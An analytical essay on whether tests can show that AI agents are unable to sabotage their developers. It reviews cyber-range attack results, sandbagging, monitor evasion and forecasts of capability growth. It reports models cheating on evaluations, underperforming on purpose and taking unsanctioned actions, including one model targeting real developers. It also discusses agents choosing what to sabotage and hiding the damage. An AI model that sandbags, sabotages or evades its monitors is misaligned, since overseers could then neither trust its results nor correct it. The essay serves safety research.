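Progress can be very uneven across levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on one set of cybersecurity challenges, where success rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy ones, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both models would probably have failed at a plan that required a step that difficult.

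### Complete attacks on test networks

Cyber ranges provide some of the best evidence on whether agents can complete whole chains of steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, starting after the attacker has gained access. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete runs, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the latest results, which come from a harder range.

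| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Average of 16 of 32 steps, no complete runs |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Average of 22 of 32 steps, 3 of 10 runs complete |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | No complete runs |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs complete |
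| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 runs complete |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs complete |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No complete runs |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 runs complete |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs complete |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

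The average number of steps completed is weak evidence of which steps are hardest. In April, the seven runs that Mythos Preview didn't finish must have averaged about 18 steps. If the model had been equally likely to fail at every step and had still finished three runs in ten, the average across all ten runs would have been about 18 steps, but AISI observed 22. The higher average could mean that the hardest steps come late in the chain, but with only ten runs it could also be chance.

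A similar question arose in July, when the open model GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones. AISI could not tell from the results whether the next step was too hard or the model was failing to sustain a long plan. The difference matters for a safety case because a model that learned to do a single hard step might get much further at once, while improvement on one step would change little if the problem was long-term planning.

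In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts of the Cooling Tower range that involve ordinary computer systems, which seem to have been an unexpected bottleneck. Its failure was therefore not evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model then completed the range three times. AISI concluded that its estimates can change substantially without the release of a new model.

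The jump in success rate was larger on Zero Energy. AISI gave this range stronger security than The Last Ones and did not deliberately plant a route through it. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it, and the two newer models completed it every time. If every step were equally difficult, raising the success rate from 5% to 95% would require cutting the error rate per step almost sixtyfold. The newer models may instead have learned to pass a bottleneck, but we can't tell from success counts alone which explanation is right.

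Those runs were also easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the model and that a setup error gave it a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for testing ability but doesn't reflect public use. Even so, the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, so time and cost would not have prevented many more attempts.

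iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in July 2026, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs on two cyber ranges. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and went as far as targeting real developers, while GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Both models were running without their makers' filters for dangerous requests.

An agent that already works inside an AI company might need fewer steps than an attacker on a cyber range. In The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to one part of the network, and much of the chain consists of getting further in. An agent that staff use to write code or run experiments may already have the access it needs. Its hardest steps would then be choosing what to sabotage and hiding the damage, which the ranges don't test.

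## Whether tests show an agent's true limits, and for how long

Every number in the compounding argument comes from a test, but testers may not draw out everything a model can do, or the model may hold back on purpose. Even an accurate result soon goes out of date, because the time horizons of leading models double every few months.

### Getting the best out of a model

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 sped up low-level code 427-fold with a new scaffold, which Anthropic described as more than double its result under the standard setup. The standard result was therefore below 214-fold, so a tester who tried only that setup would have reported that the model missed the 300-fold mark. Anthropic saw this as a sign of "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling", meaning that better software could bring out abilities the model already has.

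METR had raised a similar possibility when it suggested that voting over 1,000 samples might make Claude Opus 4 reliable on hour-long software tasks. It did not say how large the gain would be, but we can estimate it roughly. In January 2026, METR put Opus 4's 50% horizon at 101 minutes. If the hazard rate is constant, that means 66% success on one-hour tasks. If "reliable" means 95%, the 50% horizon would have to be about eight times as long, or 13.5 hours. At the average pace since 2023, models need about 13 months to improve that much.

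Switching between two ordinary scaffolds seems to matter less. When METR moved its tests to Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old system and the new one. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 in the new system, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different scores, and the gap for o3 almost disappeared on METR's larger set of tasks. The bigger risk is a new kind of scaffold that the testers haven't tried.

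Developers also put more effort into eliciting the skills they sell than the skills a saboteur would need. In the pilot, Anthropic was "not highly confident" in its elicitation on any of its three sabotage tests. A model has to do the harmful task well while staying hidden, and Anthropic found that balance difficult to tune. Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice, but thought its elicitation was so poor that it had no confidence in the results.

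Some evidence suggests that this gap is small. Anthropic had tried light training on similar sabotage tasks with slightly earlier models, and it produced no practically significant improvement. But heavier training or a better method might improve performance more.

### When the tests run out

Once most automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better scaffolding and tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The survey has an advantage over a test score because respondents were asked to allow for scaffolds that don't exist yet. They could also draw on long, untidy work that automated tests leave out.

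The result is weak statistical evidence. Even if the 16 were a random sample of well-informed staff who judged independently, it would be compatible with up to 17% of such staff believing the opposite. They probably did not judge independently, since colleagues use the same tools and hear about the same successes and failures. Staff estimates of how much the model raised productivity also varied widely, from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

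The question is also the wrong standard for judging whether a model could carry out sabotage. A junior researcher has to understand the organisation's priorities, which staff said the model struggled to do, but an agent without that skill might still be able to corrupt an experiment. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the higher level of autonomy "more tenuous than for any previous model".

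In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic published those results, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A developer could not have relied on the answer from Anthropic's staff for long. The staff may still have been right, because they were judging a different model by a harder standard and looking only three months ahead.

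Harder automated tests would help, but they take a lot of work to build. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them.

### Could a model be holding back?

An agent's mistakes are evidence of inability only if the agent is not making them on purpose. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 was faking its unreliability. METR agreed that the model was unreliable, but raised what it considered minor objections to some of Anthropic's reasons for ruling out deception.

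Anthropic had worked hard to train Opus 4 to perform better and more reliably, and expected that a model would find it very difficult to sandbag under such training. Such training rewards success, so it should tend to remove a habit of failing on purpose. METR replied that Anthropic had not described the training. If it had focused on short tasks, the model could still have held back on long ones, which are the ones that matter to the compounding argument.

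In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered sandbagging unlikely on its capability tests because it had trained the model on similar mathematics and software tasks. It found sandbagging harder to rule out on its sabotage tests, which did not resemble anything it had deliberately trained the model to do well.

Anthropic argued that a saboteur would gain little by pretending to be unreliable, because staff used Opus 4 less widely and gave it less access than they would have given a better model. METR answered that a model might still do so to hide how capable it was, or to mislead researchers about the longer-term trend, while it waited for a better opportunity. Both arguments are plausible, and which one applies depends on whether the model is seeking access now or can wait.

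Earlier models had also been unreliable and had improved gradually. Anthropic argued that for Opus 4 to be faking, models would have had to jump from real unreliability to high reliability and also acquire the ability and inclination to hide it. Without this history, the company added, it would have wanted more evidence from inside the model. METR asked Anthropic to summarise how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, because this was especially important to METR's own view of what Opus 4 could do.

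The continuity of the trend in time horizons is a good argument against a large deception but only a weak argument against a small one. A model that hid half of its true time horizon would still appear to fit the trend, because the uncertainty in METR's estimates is often larger than a factor of two.

Recent evaluations have found little sign that models sandbag on ordinary capability tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), using an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically in its evaluation. The review also caught the model cheating many times, and a model that cheats to raise its score is probably not trying to look weak on that task. Anthropic saw no evidence of sandbagging in Opus 4.6 that would affect its safety decisions. The model's scores on two tests related to chemical,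 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons fell modestly during training. Anthropic could not explain the drop but did not believe sandbagging was the cause.

Anthropic has also tested whether models can sandbag when asked. It told Opus 4 to do deliberately poor work on machine-learning research without alerting a weaker model that was monitoring it. Opus 4 usually either sabotaged the work so obviously that the monitor caught it or did an adequate job.

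A newer model might do better, and deliberate underperformance is hard to recognise. Anthropic tested an automated auditor on ten versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5 that it had instructed to behave oddly. The auditor identified seven, but one of the three it missed was passively underperforming on research, which Anthropic noted could be confused with ordinary weakness. Reading a model's reasoning may not show whether it is underperforming deliberately. Anthropic acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning.

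### How long a result lasts

METR originally found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Its January 2026 update gave a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest figure as 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

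Suppose a sabotage plan would take an expert 167 hours, about one working month, and an agent has a 12-hour horizon, as METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach 167 hours. At 4.3 months per doubling, that takes about 16 months, so by about June 2027 the best agents would complete the plan half the time.

A safety case would fail much earlier, since even a 1% chance of success may be too high. The time left before agents reach a given chance of success is

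Months left = d × log₂(L / (R × T))

Here *L* is the length of the plan, *T* is the agent's current 50% horizon and *d* is the doubling time in months. *R* is the task length, as a multiple of the horizon, at which the success rate falls to the chosen level. For a 1% success rate, *R* is 6.6 under a constant hazard rate, 23 under the Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, and 99 under the log-logistic curve with a slope of 1.

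The last column of the table assumes that GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Curve | Chance of success in February 2026 (12-hour horizon) | When success reaches 1% | Chance of success in November 2026 (40-hour horizon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.006% | About 5 months after February | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 3.5% | About 3 months before February | 20% |
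| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 7% | About a year before February | 19% |

In February, a developer assuming a constant hazard rate would have put the chance of success far below 0.1%. By November, the same assumption gives 6%. On the other two curves, the chance of success had already passed 1% before METR measured the 12-hour horizon. The compounding argument now fails on all three curves for a plan of this length.

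The argument might still work for a longer plan. Suppose the plan would take an expert 2,000 hours, about a working year, the agent's horizon is 40 hours, and the developer wants its chance of success to stay below 0.1%. With a constant hazard rate and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the result would hold for about eight months. It would hold for only four months if the true horizon were 2.3 times the estimate, the size of systematic error ErnestScribbler considered. Under the Weibull curve, it would hold for less than two weeks even if the horizon were exactly right. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks just to run its tests and check the results.

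Testing once a year would therefore be too infrequent. It would be reasonable to test every three or four months, which is about how long the horizon takes to double, and again before anyone uses a new model or a much better scaffold. The safety margin also has to cover growth until the next test. The horizon grows by a factor of about 2.2 in four months, and allowing for measurement error of a factor of 2.3 brings the total to 5. To keep success below 0.1%, the plan would have to be about 50 times as long as the measured horizon under a constant hazard rate, or 230 times under the Weibull curve. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, that is about one working year or four and a half working years, respectively.

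This trend describes the best model available at each date, so a single model doesn't follow it. A safety case limited to one model in one scaffold can last longer, until someone improves the scaffold. But developers replace their models often, and the horizon can jump when they do. As Cotra notes, Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, an increase that would have taken about five months at the average pace.

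The doubling time is more certain than the horizon. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and this possible bias remains untested. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts 50% success on the 167-hour plan between 13 and 20 months after February.

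Progress may also be speeding up. METR studied how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. Its central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). If horizons also grew twice as fast, a safety case would last half as long. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

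Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate how fast time horizons would grow. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, Cotra considered those forecasts much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a working week, or about 40 hours.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a larger error. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that horizons without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes. A developer who relied on that forecast to argue that models must plan in writing would have been wrong within months.

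### From clean tests to messy work

Agents may be worse at sabotage than these calculations suggest. METR calls its standard tasks much "cleaner" than real work, and has found that agents perform substantially worse when they are scored on the whole result instead of only what a program can check.

Tests on real work support this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on its own work, including the two that score highest on its general capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's agents are uneven even within AI research. Without help, they complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but they fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run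 checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

One reason for the gap is that developers can more easily train models on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Much sabotage would fit that description, including corrupting a dataset to change a future model. Anthropic also says it did not design any of Opus 4.6's training to improve performance on tasks like those in Anthropic's sabotage tests, so the model would have had little relevant practice.

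METR's way of measuring time also strengthens the inability argument. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time. Someone who already knows the company's systems would usually be faster. If a developer's own engineers estimate that a sabotage plan would take 167 hours, the same plan might take METR's contractors much longer. The developer would overestimate the agent's chance of success if it compared the engineers' estimate directly with METR's horizon.

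But a short horizon on everyday work doesn't guarantee that long plans will fail. Naam gives figures that imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks. If agents succeed about half the time on three-hour tasks, as the 46% figure suggests, their 50% horizon is about 15 times as long as their 80% horizon. On the log-logistic curve with a slope of 1, the ratio would be only four, so success on everyday work may fall more slowly with task length than that curve predicts. A log-logistic curve through those two points gives an agent about an 11% chance of completing a 167-hour plan. This is a long extrapolation, and the two figures may not cover the same tasks, but a developer can't rule out a chance that high from the 12-minute figure alone.

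The gap between tests and real work might also offer only temporary protection. If horizons on everyday research are 33 times shorter than METR's, as Naam's comparison suggests for OpenAI, they would reach today's test results in about 18 months at the current pace. It could take longer, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A developer who wants to rely on this delay would have to measure the gap on tasks that resemble sabotage of its own systems, including the tidiest routes an agent could take, where the gap would probably be smallest.
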